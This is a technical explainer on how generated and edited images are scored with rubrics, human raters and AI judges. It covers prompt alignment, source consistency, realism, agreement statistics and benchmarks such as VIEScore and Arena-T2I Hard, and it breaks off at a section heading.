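# Scoring generated and edited images with rubrics: prompt alignment, source consistency, realism and visual quality

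## What is scored, who scores it, and how agreement with people is measured

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many generators can also edit an existing picture according to an instruction. Developers want to know which models do this well and where they go wrong, but nobody can look through tens of thousands of outputs with equal care. So people, and increasingly other AI models, score the outputs against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with instructions for turning what a scorer sees into a score. The scores are used to rank models on leaderboards, and some developers also train new image models to score higher.

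Researchers disagree about how to score images. Some grade every image on the same few dimensions, some write a separate list of small questions for each prompt, and others skip written criteria and train a model to predict which images people prefer. All of them defend their method by its agreement with human judgement, but that agreement can be measured in several ways, and the same scorer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

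### The two tasks

The scorer has a prompt and an image in generation, and a source image, an instruction and a result in editing. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023), a library and benchmark for comparing image models, represents generation as y = f(p) and editing as y = f(p, I), where p is the text, I the source image and y the output. Some versions of these tasks add inputs, such as a mask marking the region to change or reference pictures of a particular dog that must appear in the new image.

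An edited image can fail in a way that a generated one can't, because it also has to preserve parts of the source image. A generated picture of "a blue car outside a house" can contain any house, but an edit has to keep the house that was already there. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) found that some editing models returned the input unchanged and others drew an entirely new picture. The rates varied widely by model. Editors such as OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit drew a new picture in about 17 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for IC-Edit.

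### Four dimensions and a blue car

Prompt alignment is how fully an image shows what the prompt or instruction asked for. Source consistency is how well an edited image keeps everything in the source image that the instruction did not ask to change. For example, a model might be given a photograph of a red car in front of a house and the instruction "make the red car blue". The edit fails on prompt alignment if the car is still red, and on source consistency if the car is blue but the house has gained a window.

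If the car is blue and the house is intact, but the car's shadow falls towards the sun, the image fails on realism. Realism covers whether light, shadow, perspective, materials and physics look as they would in the world or in the requested style, so a cartoon car can have cartoon reflections. If the number plate shows shapes that resemble letters but spell nothing, the image loses marks for visual quality because it contains an artefact, which is a visible production defect.

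Visual quality, the broadest of the four terms, means how good the image is apart from what the user asked for, so strictly speaking it covers realism as well as artefacts. Realism is still worth naming separately, because a sharp, clean image can have an impossible shadow. The rating guide in *ImagenHub* makes roughly this split inside its score for perceptual quality (PQ). It lists distortions, watermarks, blurred faces and unusual body parts in one column, and wrong shadows, wrong lighting and a wrong sense of distance in another. Some rubrics also put aesthetics under visual quality. *TerraVis* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, separates aesthetic appeal (composition, pleasing light, harmonious colour) from technical quality, which covers problems such as blur and compression damage.

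These criteria overlap a little. The garbled plate was legible in the source photograph, so it is also a failure of source consistency. If the car stands on a wet road, its reflection must also turn blue for the image to look realistic, although the instruction did not mention the road.

Papers use "consistency" to mean different things. In *ImagenHub*, semantic consistency (SC) is one score for how well the output fits all of its inputs, so it falls if the car stays red or if the house changes. In *TerraVis*, consistency means agreement with the real world, whatever the prompt was, which is close to realism. In *EditTransfer++* (2026), it can mean that an editor makes the same change when it starts from different random seeds, and in *Setting the Stage* (2025), that a new image shows the same place as a reference picture. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-consistency" for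 a property of an automatic scorer, whether it gives the same verdict on a second run. Source consistency has only the meaning given above, that the house stays as it was.

### What the older scores measured

Before language models could process images, researchers mostly relied on three automatic scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets of features are. It can't score a single image, and it ignores the prompt. CLIPScore compares one image with one text. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images, usually the source and the result, by the distance between their features in a neural network. A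 lower LPIPS means the images look more alike.

Each of these captures only one relation. *ImagenHub* shows how this affects a comparison of image editors. Its human raters scored semantic consistency (SC) from 0 to 1.

| Editor | LPIPS (lower is closer to source) | CLIPScore (higher is closer to text) | SC from people | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicBrush | 0.22 | 0.2675 | 0.51 | Best of the eight editors |
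| Text2Live | 0.17 | 0.2628 | 0.02 | Often returns the input |
| SDEdit | 0.61 | 0.2872 | 0.04 | Often replaces the background |

Human raters found Text2Live and SDEdit close to useless, yet each had the best score of the eight editors on one automatic metric. Text2Live had the best LPIPS, which measures similarity to the source image, because it left the photograph almost unchanged. SDEdit had the best CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, because an entirely new picture of a blue car still matches the words "blue car".

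Reporting the two scores side by side only partly solves the problem. It exposes SDEdit, whose LPIPS is terrible, but not Text2Live, which trails MagicBrush on CLIPScore by less than 0.005. Differences that small are hard to interpret because the average CLIPScore of any decent method falls between about 0.25 and 0.35, as *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that the two kinds of score conflict. Successfully replacing a large object makes the result less like the source, which worsens its similarity score.

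Rubrics are meant to provide detail that metrics such as LPIPS and CLIPScore lack. Even an accurate score doesn't show what changed or went wrong in an image. A poor LPIPS score, for example, doesn't distinguish a repainted car from a rebuilt house, and neither metric was designed to check the direction of shadows.

### Who scores, and in what format

Human ratings are the reference against which other scoring methods are judged, but they are slow to collect. For *ImagenHub*, three raters scored each model, each rating 150 to 200 images in one go, and the organisers rejected raters who did badly on a few obvious cases. Zang and colleagues used twelve experts with a background in image editing. They collected 162,360 ratings to test ten models on 1,353 edits, with three dimensions per edit and four experts per dimension.

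A judge, in this literature, is a multimodal language model (one that takes images and text) that scores or compares images. Its instructions include the rubric, and it can give reasons along with its score; *VIEScore* is an early example. A reward model, such as ImageReward, PickScore or HPS v2, is trained to predict human ratings or preferences. Users can give a judge a new criterion by adding it to the instructions, whereas a reward model of this kind reflects the preferences in its training data. Other tools each check one narrow property. Object detectors check whether the requested objects are present, LPIPS measures similarity, and older measures such as NIQE and BRISQUE assess blur and distortion.

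Any of these scorers can work pointwise, scoring each image by itself. A good pointwise rubric defines its levels. For edits that add an object, Zang and colleagues give a 1 when nothing appeared or the addition is corrupt, a 3 when the object is the right kind but has a key attribute wrong, and a 5 when every stated attribute is correct. Pointwise scoring is convenient because old results stay valid when a new model is added, but it relies on scorers applying each level the same way from one image to the next.

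Pairwise scoring avoids that by asking which of two images is better, but a judge may favour whichever image comes first. Li and colleagues therefore ask twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same image wins both times; otherwise they record a tie. They then convert wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 200-point lead implies a 76 percent chance of winning the next comparison. A pairwise score doesn't show whether either image is good. If the prompt asks for a blue car and both images show a red one, one of them can still win.

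A checklist breaks the rubric into small questions for one prompt, usually answered yes or no. For the running example, the questions might cover whether the car is blue, whether the house has the same windows, whether the shadow falls away from the sun and whether the plate is readable. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on combining several reference pictures, the human study covered 5,924 such answers for 800 images, or about seven per image.

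### What "agreement" means

Four statistics do most of the work in comparing automatic scores with people.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a judge orders five images as people do but swaps the top two, the result is 0.9. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so it does not show whether a judge gives every image two points too many. For that reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, reports the average size of the error alongside the correlation.

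Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the automatic scorer picks the image that people preferred. Guessing gives 50 percent. Pointwise scores can be used too, by counting the higher-scoring image as the preferred one. Accuracy can depend heavily on how ties are handled, so a figure is hard to interpret without its tie rule. Li and colleagues tested a scorer on pairs in which people saw a clear winner. When ties were allowed, it chose one in nearly 40 percent of cases and matched people in only 54.9 percent. Without that option, it matched people in 83.9 percent.

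Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement when two scorers sort items into categories. Suppose a person and a judge each look at 100 edited number plates, and each calls 90 fine and 10 garbled. Two scorers labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 82 plates on average. If the person and the judge agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure is fair because the judge found only three of the ten plates that the person called garbled. The size of the correction varies between datasets, so similar raw agreement can give different kappas. In *MDMR-Bench*, the judge Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people at a rate of 0.853, with a kappa of 0.642. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested judges of text, the best judge had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

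Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of scorers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can treat a scale as ordered, so that 0 against 0.5 counts as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 1. Ordering makes a visible difference for the editor MagicBrush, whose *ImagenHub* ratings give an alpha of 0.67 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. Fleiss' kappa is a relative of Cohen's that ignores order. Papers mostly use alpha to check how well human raters agree with each other, and that agreement limits how well any judge could be expected to agree with them. Li and colleagues also use it on a single judge, treating five repeated runs as five raters. A high value there means that the judge is stable, though it may be repeating the same mistake.

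### Right about models, wrong about images

All of these statistics depend on whether the researcher compares scores for individual images (instance-level agreement) or rankings of image models (system-level agreement). Suppose models A and B each edit the same five photographs, and people and a judge score the results from 1 to 5.

| Photograph | A, people | A, judge | B, people | B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
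| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The judge's average scores for A and B exactly match people's, so it also ranks A ahead of B. But it picks the image people preferred only for photograph 3, a pairwise accuracy of 20 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The usual correlation formulas, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out for text, show the same difference between individual photographs and averages. Instance-level correlation is computed within each photograph and then averaged, which gives −0.6 here. System-level correlation is computed on each model's average score, which gives 1.

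In real cases, agreement on single items is also weaker than agreement on rankings, though the gap is less extreme. The judge in *GenArena* picked the human choice in 68.0 percent of pairs, while its ranking of models on basic edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between the outputs of unnamed models. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tests whether generated scenes stay physically consistent as the viewer moves. Its automatic ranking of six systems differed from the human one only in the order of the last two, but one of the underlying measures had a correlation of just 0.348 with human judgments on single items. With only six systems ranked, the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

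Averaging helps only when the judge's mistakes fall evenly across models. If a judge always fails to detect garbled number plates, and model A garbles far more of them than model B, scoring a thousand more photographs will just make the wrong ranking look more certain. A leaderboard needs only the order of the models, but someone choosing between two edits or filtering a training set relies on each image's score, so averaging across a model's outputs doesn't help them.

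## The case for a few fixed dimensions scored by a general model

The simplest kind of rubric scores every image on the same few questions, such as whether the image model did what the user asked and whether the result looks right. Because the questions never change, scores for different prompts, image models and even tasks are on the same scale. A general-purpose multimodal model can answer the questions without training on human ratings, and can give a reason for each score that a developer can check against the image.

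### The human rubric

Human raters scored images on fixed dimensions before general models did. Before Ku and colleagues published *ImagenHub*, research groups used their own test images and guidelines, and some relied on a single rater, so nobody could compare scores across papers. *ImagenHub* uses one rubric for seven tasks, from text-to-image generation to putting a particular dog into a new scene. Raters give every image two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1.

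| Score | Semantic consistency (SC) | Perceptual quality (PQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The image ignores at least one input altogether, for example an edit with a different background | Obvious distortion makes the objects unrecognisable |
| 0.5 | The image follows every input to some extent, but at least one only in part | The objects are recognisable, but there are some artefacts or something looks unnatural |
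| 1 | The image follows most of every input, so the overall idea is right | The image looks genuine |

SC is the lowest of the individual input scores, SC = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₖ). An edit that turns the car blue but swaps the house for a beach gets 0, the same as an edit that ignores the instruction. Wrong text also counts as a failure to follow the prompt. In one example for raters, a sign doesn't correctly spell "Deep Learning", and the image gets 0.5 for SC but 1 for PQ.

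The three levels are a compromise. With two, the scores became too extreme. Adding a fourth lowered Fleiss' kappa for all three models in the trial, for example from 0.35 to 0.25 for PhotoSwap. But Krippendorff's alpha, which unlike Fleiss' kappa takes the order of the levels into account, rose slightly for PhotoSwap, from 0.46 to 0.50. The evidence against a fourth level is therefore weaker than it seems from kappa alone.

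The overall score is the geometric mean, O = √(SC × PQ). Ku and colleagues chose it because editors like Text2Live can return a photograph unchanged. Such an image gets 0 for SC and 1 for PQ, so its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

A shared scale allows comparisons that separate metrics can't support. The best text-to-image model, DALL-E 3, scored 0.76 overall, the best text-guided editor 0.47, and the best model at combining two reference subjects 0.29, so editing was well behind generation in 2023. Scoring SC and PQ separately also makes it possible to compare models' strengths. Midjourney scored higher than DALL-E 3 on PQ (0.92 to 0.79) and lower on SC (0.67 to 0.79). Their overall scores were too close to rank with confidence, since they differed by 0.03 and each had a standard deviation of at least 0.07.

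When Ku and colleagues used the rubric to check rankings from published papers, their results matched 83 percent of them. Raters agreed with each other moderately well, with an alpha above 0.4 for 76 percent of the models. The main drawback was the cost of hiring people, which an automatic judge removes.

### From raters to a judge

In *VIEScore*, Ku and colleagues kept the two dimensions and had a multimodal language model score them. Scoring an edit takes two rounds.

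1. The judge receives the source image, the edited image and the instruction. It gives one score from 0 to 10 for editing success and another for "overediting". The second name is confusing, because a 10 is good: it means that the result is recognisably the original with a minimal but effective change.
2. The judge receives only the edited image. It gives one score from 0 to 10 for naturalness and another for artefacts, following the split in *ImagenHub*'s rating guide.

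The second round leaves out the inputs because they confused the judge when it was scoring quality.

The semantic consistency (SC) questions depend on the image model's inputs. Text-to-image generation has one question, about whether the image follows the prompt. Combining two reference subjects has three, one about the prompt and one about each subject's likeness. The perceptual quality (PQ) questions are the same for all seven tasks.

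The 0–10 scale is based on the human data. When three raters each choose 0, 0.5 or 1, their average can take seven values between 0 and 1. Dividing a 0–10 score by ten gives eleven possible values over the same range, which is roughly as fine.

The overall score combines the lowest sub-score on each side:

O = √(min(SC sub-scores) × min(PQ sub-scores))

Suppose the edit turns the car blue but also adds a floor to the house and slightly smears the number plate. The judge gives 9 for editing success, 3 for overediting, 8 for naturalness and 6 for artefacts. The lower scores are 3 and 6, so O = √(3 × 6) = √18 ≈ 4.24. A plain average of the four would be 6.5, which seems too high for an edit that also changed the house.

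Taking the minimum means that strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another. A perfect shade of blue would raise that sub-score from 9 to 10 but leave O at 4.24, while restoring the house would raise the overediting sub-score to 9 and O to 7.35. But O ignores everything except the two lowest sub-scores. If naturalness dropped from 8 to 6, the image would be worse and O would stay the same.

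The judge also gives a short written reason for its score. A developer who reads that the house has gained a floor knows what to fix. Ku and colleagues describe the reason as coming before the score, but the answer template in their appendix puts the score first. A language model writes its answer in order, so with that template the reason can explain the score but can't have informed it. Ku and colleagues also found that judges could correctly recognise problems with naturalness and artefacts, yet give quality scores that varied as much as people's did, so the written reason may be more useful than the score.

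### The test against human ratings

The test used 14,403 human ratings from *ImagenHub*, covering 29 image models and seven tasks. Ku and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings for each image model's outputs. They then averaged across models and tasks with Fisher's z-transformation, which converts each correlation r to artanh r before averaging and converts the mean back. The figures therefore show how well a judge ranks the outputs of a single image model. The rows for human raters give the correlation between people.

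| Task and scorer | SC | PQ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks: human raters | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.45 |
| All seven tasks: GPT-4o | 0.446 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Text-to-image: human raters | 0.504 | 0.364 | 0.465 |
| Text-to-image: GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.393 |
| Text-to-image: CLIPScore | −0.082 | −0.011 | −0.088 |
| Text-guided editing: human raters | 0.423 | 0.505 | 0.418 |
| Text-guided editing: GPT-4o | 0.406 | 0.486 | 0.382 |
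| Text-guided editing: GPT-4V | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.246 |
| Text-guided editing: LPIPS | 0.096 | 0.250 | 0.114 |

On SC, GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other. It was further behind on PQ, especially for generated images. People also agreed less about the quality of generated images (0.364, against 0.505 for edits). Ku and colleagues suggest that differences in eyesight, screen resolution and leniency might explain some of the disagreement about quality.

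CLIPScore's correlation with human SC scores was slightly below zero, even though it is designed to compare images with text. It therefore didn't help find the images that people thought matched the prompt.

Other automatic metrics did better, but only on particular tasks, while GPT-4o beat them on those tasks and still worked on the others. DINO, which compares images by features from a vision model trained without labels, is good at telling whether a picture shows a particular subject, such as a specific dog. For images generated from one given subject, its overall correlation was 0.425, compared with 0.464 for GPT-4o. For images combining two subjects, DINO's correlation fell to 0.096, while GPT-4o's was 0.414. LPIPS reached 0.413 on images generated from a guide such as an edge map, where GPT-4o reached 0.544, just above the human figure of 0.531.

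The rankings of image models also looked encouraging, although Ku and colleagues tested these with GPT-4V, the weaker judge. Its ranking correlated positively with the human one for every task. The correlation was 0.90 for five text-to-image models, 0.67 for eight text-guided editors and only 0.20 for four models that generate a given subject. It was 1 for two tasks, but one compared three models and the other just two, so those results could easily be due to chance.

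Scoring without training still requires a capable judge. BLIP-2 and Fuyu, two open models, gave mostly or entirely zeros. LLaVA could follow the instructions, but its overall correlation with human ratings was 0.09. Including a worked example often helps language models, but here it reduced agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o's correlation on PQ fell from 0.340 to 0.117. The written reasons showed that judges confused the example images with the image they were meant to score.

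A better judge did help. With the rubric unchanged, replacing GPT-4V with GPT-4o raised the SC correlation for text-guided editing from 0.261 to 0.406. This may be the best argument for the approach, because the rubric can benefit from progress in general models without new ratings or retraining. It is also cheap to run, and the experiments with GPT-4V and GPT-4o cost about 500 dollars in total.

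These 2024 results come from the May version of GPT-4o and image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and InstructPix2Pix. Both judges and images have improved a lot since then, so the correlations could be higher or lower today. An SDEdit output with an entirely new background is easy to mark down, but a current editor is more likely to make a small change, such as moving one window, and judges already missed some small edits in 2024.

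### What later editing benchmarks kept and changed

Zang and colleagues describe *VIEScore* as the groundwork for a series of editing benchmarks with stronger judges. One of these, GEdit-Bench, also uses a general model as the judge, but its instructions come from real users, whereas earlier benchmarks often used templates or synthetic prompts.

Two other papers also changed the dimensions. *ImgEdit* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score common edits such as adding, removing or replacing an object. *UniREditBench* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score 2,700 edits that require some reasoning, such as showing what happens when a paddle moves backwards through water or drawing the correct path through a maze.

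| Scheme | Dimension | Question asked | Inputs shown | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VIEScore* | SC: editing success | Does the result follow the instruction? | Source, instruction, result | 0–10 |
| *VIEScore* | SC: overediting | Is the result a minimal but effective edit of the source? | Source, instruction, result | 0–10 |
| *VIEScore* | PQ: naturalness | Do distance, shadow and lighting look right? | Result | 0–10 |
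| *VIEScore* | PQ: artefacts | Is the image free of distortion, watermarks and unusual body parts? | Result | 0–10 |
| *ImgEdit* | Instruction adherence | Does the result do what the instruction asked? | Source, instruction, result | 1–5 |
| *ImgEdit* | Editing quality | How well did the editor change the target region? | Source, instruction, result | 1–5, at most the adherence score |
| *ImgEdit* | Detail preservation | Are the other regions intact? | Source, instruction, result | 1–5, at most the adherence score |
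| *UniREditBench* | Instruction following | Does the result show the intended effect? | Source, instruction, result, reference image, reference text | 1–5 |
| *UniREditBench* | Visual consistency | Are unrelated regions and attributes unchanged? | Source, instruction, result | 1–5 |
| *UniREditBench* | Visual quality | Is the image realistic and free of artefacts? | Result | 1–5 |

Most importantly, both newer schemes report source consistency as a separate score. *VIEScore* also scores it, but takes the lower of its two sub-scores as SC. An SC of 3 could mean that the editor left the car red or that it altered the house, and a developer would need the sub-scores or the written reason to find out which. The newer schemes show the difference in their headline scores, so someone who cares more about preserving photographs than about ambitious edits can choose an editor accordingly.

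They also combine the scores differently. Ye and colleagues treat following the instruction as fundamental, so neither of the other two scores can exceed the adherence score. According to Zang and colleagues, the final score is then the average of the three. This penalizes ignoring the instruction much more heavily than damaging the rest of the picture. If the car stays red and adherence is 1, the edit gets 1 even if the house is perfectly preserved. If the car is a perfect blue but the house is ruined, the edit might get 5, 5 and 1, which averages 3.67.

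Han and colleagues use a weighted sum:

overall score = 0.5 × instruction following + 0.3 × visual consistency + 0.2 × visual quality

This weighted score has no cap, so it partly brings back the problem with Text2Live. An editor that returns a good photograph untouched could get 1 for instruction following and 5 for each of the others, for an overall score of 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.0 out of 5. Han and colleagues tried six sets of weights and chose the one that correlated best with human experts. But the six correlations ranged only from 0.835 to 0.841, which is little evidence that any one set is better than the others.

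Fixed dimensions make results comparable across tasks in these benchmarks, as they did in *ImagenHub*. GPT-4o's image generator scored 92 out of 100 on *UniREditBench* for changing a pose and 46 for a gem-swapping puzzle. Because the questions are the same for both tasks, the gap is evidence about the model. Ye and colleagues make the same point when they criticise I2EBench, an earlier benchmark, for using a different metric for each kind of edit, which they argue misses what different edits have in common.

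Comparability depends on keeping the same judge. When Han and colleagues rescored their benchmark with an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the five closed image models stayed in the same order, but GPT-4o's lead over Google's Nano Banana shrank from about five points to just over one. Two of the advantages claimed for this approach, adopting better judges as they appear and keeping old and new scores comparable, therefore conflict unless someone rescores all the old images with each new judge.

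### Does the judge know what matters?

The main objection is that general questions don't specify what matters in a particular image, so the judge has to guess. Suppose the prompt is "a man in a red coat feeding three pigeons outside a bakery" and the image has everything except the third pigeon. Asked to rate how well the image follows the prompt from 0 to 10, a judge might give 9 if it treats the number of pigeons as a detail, or 5 if it treats it as a requirement. The rubric doesn't specify which to use, and the same judge might treat numbers as details in one image and as requirements in the next.

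Edits have the same difficulty. If an edit to turn a car blue also turns its reflection in the wet road blue, a judge could count the change in the reflection as overediting or as good work. The human rubric in *ImagenHub* is no more precise. It gives a score of 1 when the "overall idea is correct", and a rater has to decide what the overall idea was.

Defenders of fixed dimensions can answer that the judge is given the prompt, and a strong model can work out that "three pigeons" means three. If one is missing from the image, the judge's written reason should show whether it detected the error. A general question like "Is the image free of artefacts?" also covers faults that nobody thought to list in advance, such as a bakery door with two handles.

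Ye and colleagues also keep the same three dimensions for every edit, but they write a detailed scoring guide for each type of edit, so a 3 for removing an object needn't mean the same as a 3 for changing a style. These guides help when edits of one type tend to fail in similar ways, but they can't cover details specific to a single prompt, such as the number of pigeons.

Han and colleagues go further by giving the judge a description of the intended effect and a reference image of a correct answer for each test case. In one of their examples, a judge with only the description gave a high score to a maze solution that contained an extra, wrong path. Given the reference image too, the judge could compare the two mazes directly.

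They tested this with six human experts and 200 samples from four image models. The judge's scores were closest to the experts' when it had both references, whatever score the experts had given. Even so, its average error was largest for instruction following, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.57 for visual consistency and 0.47 for visual quality.

References also add work. The approach was originally appealing because the same few questions would work for any image, but with references someone has to prepare an answer for each test case. Han and colleagues could produce many of theirs with Python programs because games have rules, but eight annotators still had to check the data by hand. References also suit edits with one correct result, such as drawing the path through a maze, better than open-ended edits such as "give the man a hat", where a judge shown one particular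 hat might mark down other good results.

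## The case for a checklist written for each prompt

A checklist gives each requirement in the prompt its own question, so the judge doesn't have to guess which requirements matter. For the prompt about the man feeding three pigeons outside a bakery, one question would be "Are there exactly three pigeons?", and an image with only two would lose that point.

Small questions should also be easier to answer. A judge rating prompt alignment from 0 to 10 has to check everything in the prompt and decide how much each fault matters, but to answer "Is there a bakery?" it only has to look for a bakery. A developer can see what went wrong from the failed questions, and can sort them by type to see whether an image model is worse at counting or at spelling. The checklist can also grow with the prompt, so a short prompt might need six questions and a page-long one seventy.

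### From separate questions to a tree

The method dates from early 2023, when *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. Given "A photo of three dogs", GPT-3 picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the second with choices from 1 to 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

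These scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. They were also more detailed, showing that image models of the time were good at colours and materials but struggled with counting, spatial relations and scenes with several objects.

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the filtered questions by hand and found only seven unreasonable. But a reasonable question can still distort a score. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) examined TIFA's questions for 30 prompts and found that only 65.4 percent were unique. A duplicate counts the same requirement twice. About a fifth of the questions covered more than one fact. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle could be missing or the wrong color. A model could also contradict itself by answering that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle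 was blue.

Cho and colleagues therefore split question writing into three steps. A language model lists the separate facts in the prompt, turns each into a yes/no question, and then records which questions depend on which others. On the same 30 prompts, 96.5 percent of the questions covered a single fact and 97.5 percent were unique.

The third step produces a tree (strictly a directed acyclic graph, because a question can have two parents). If the answer to a parent question is no, the judge skips the questions below it. Here is a tree for "two brown dogs beside a sign reading OPEN", applied to two images. Image A shows a brown dog and a black dog beside a sign reading "OPNE". Image B shows a correctly spelled sign and no dogs.

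| Question | Depends on | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a dog? | – | Yes | No |
| 2. Are there exactly two dogs? | 1 | Yes | Skipped |
| 3. Are all the dogs brown? | 1 | No | Skipped |
| 4. Is there a sign? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Does the sign read "OPEN"? | 4 | No | Yes |
| 6. Are the dogs beside the sign? | 1 and 4 | Yes | Skipped |
| Score | | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

The scores follow the rule in *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie et al., 2026), which counts a skipped question as a failure and keeps it in the total. Dropping skipped questions from the total would give image B 2/3, the same as image A, even though B has no dogs. Without the tree, the judge would have to answer all six questions, and one careless "yes" about the colour of the missing dogs would raise image B to 3/6.

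As a side effect of this rule, objects that the prompt describes in more detail are worth more points. An image loses four points for leaving out the dogs and three for leaving out the sign, only because the prompt includes more details about the dogs. A user who wanted a picture of a shop sign might care much more about the sign.

### Two ways to avoid writing questions

GenEval, also from 2023, checks images with an object detector. Its prompts follow templates, so the objects, numbers, colours and positions to look for are known in advance. This avoids badly worded questions, but it works only for properties that a detector can measure. Hu and colleagues had raised the same objection to an earlier detector-based method, which couldn't check activities, materials, weather or the time of day.

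VQAScore goes to the other extreme and asks a single question about the whole prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, define it as

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes", so it can be any value between 0 and 1.

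Lin and colleagues argue against checklists because splitting a sentence can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Davidsonian Scene Graph produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" An image in which the angry person has the phone could pass every such question. When Lin and colleagues used the same question-answering models for each approach, a single question about the whole prompt did better than TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph on tests of matching similar captions to the right images.

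This is good evidence that the early checklists lost information about who was doing what. A better writer could avoid the problem in this example by asking "Is the person on the phone happy?" and making it depend on "Is someone on the phone?" The single question, however, doesn't show which part of the prompt the image missed, and it becomes less useful as prompts get longer. If every image misses something in a 400-word prompt, the correct answer is "no" for all of them, and only the probabilities can distinguish a near miss from a very poor match.

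### Thirty questions per prompt

*Arena-T2I Hard* is a benchmark of 310 long prompts with many requirements, which Ban and colleagues chose from the public voting site LMArena (also known as Arena). The average prompt has about 430 words and 31 checklist questions.

Gemini 3 Pro writes one list of questions for each prompt without seeing any image, and the same list is used to score every image model. It is instructed to ask about one visible attribute per question, cover the whole prompt, and note which other questions each question depends on. Gemini 3 Flash then judges each image by answering the questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the total number of questions.

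Even the best of the eleven image models missed many requirements. For a portrait prompt that broke down into 74 questions, it failed about 17, including those about the lip ring, the exact wording of a tattoo and two pupils in each eye. The table shows five of the models. DPG-Bench is an older benchmark with shorter prompts, and DSG is the prompt set that Cho and colleagues released.

| Image model | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG | Rank in public votes |
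|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 8 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 42 |

Recraft V4 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 score less than one point apart out of 100 on DPG-Bench, but 18 points apart on the harder prompts, so the older benchmark had become too easy to distinguish them.

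Voters ranked those two models in the opposite order. Ban and colleagues conclude that public rank is a weak guide to prompt alignment, because voters sometimes care more about how an image looks. That may be a little too strong, since their figures for all eleven models give a Spearman correlation of about 0.64 between the two rankings. The votes therefore provide some information about alignment.

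A more direct test compared the judges' individual answers with a person's. One annotator answered 1,810 yes/no questions about 100 images, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 93.0 percent of the answers. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with about 72 percent. On the questions where the annotator answered "no", the two better judges wrongly answered "yes" 15 to 19 percent of the time, and the weakest, Qwen3-VL-32B, did so about half the time. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a much weaker model than those on the leaderboard. The stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

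The judges did slightly better with the whole list at once than with one question at a time. A judge that gets the questions separately can also contradict itself in ways the tree doesn't prevent. When Gemini 3 Flash was asked one question at a time about a picture of the Hindu god Vishnu, it answered that he did not have exactly eight arms but did have four on the left and four on the right. When it got the full list, it answered "no" to all three questions.

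Scores also depend on who writes the checklist. When Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set of questions, averaging about 43 per prompt, every model's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09. The models' ranking barely changed (the Spearman correlation between the two sets was 0.98), but for a single prompt, the correlation between the models' scores under the two sets averaged only about 0.68. Changing the writer therefore has little effect on a leaderboard of this size, but it could easily change which of two images scores higher on a given prompt.

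### Giving the questions weights and levels

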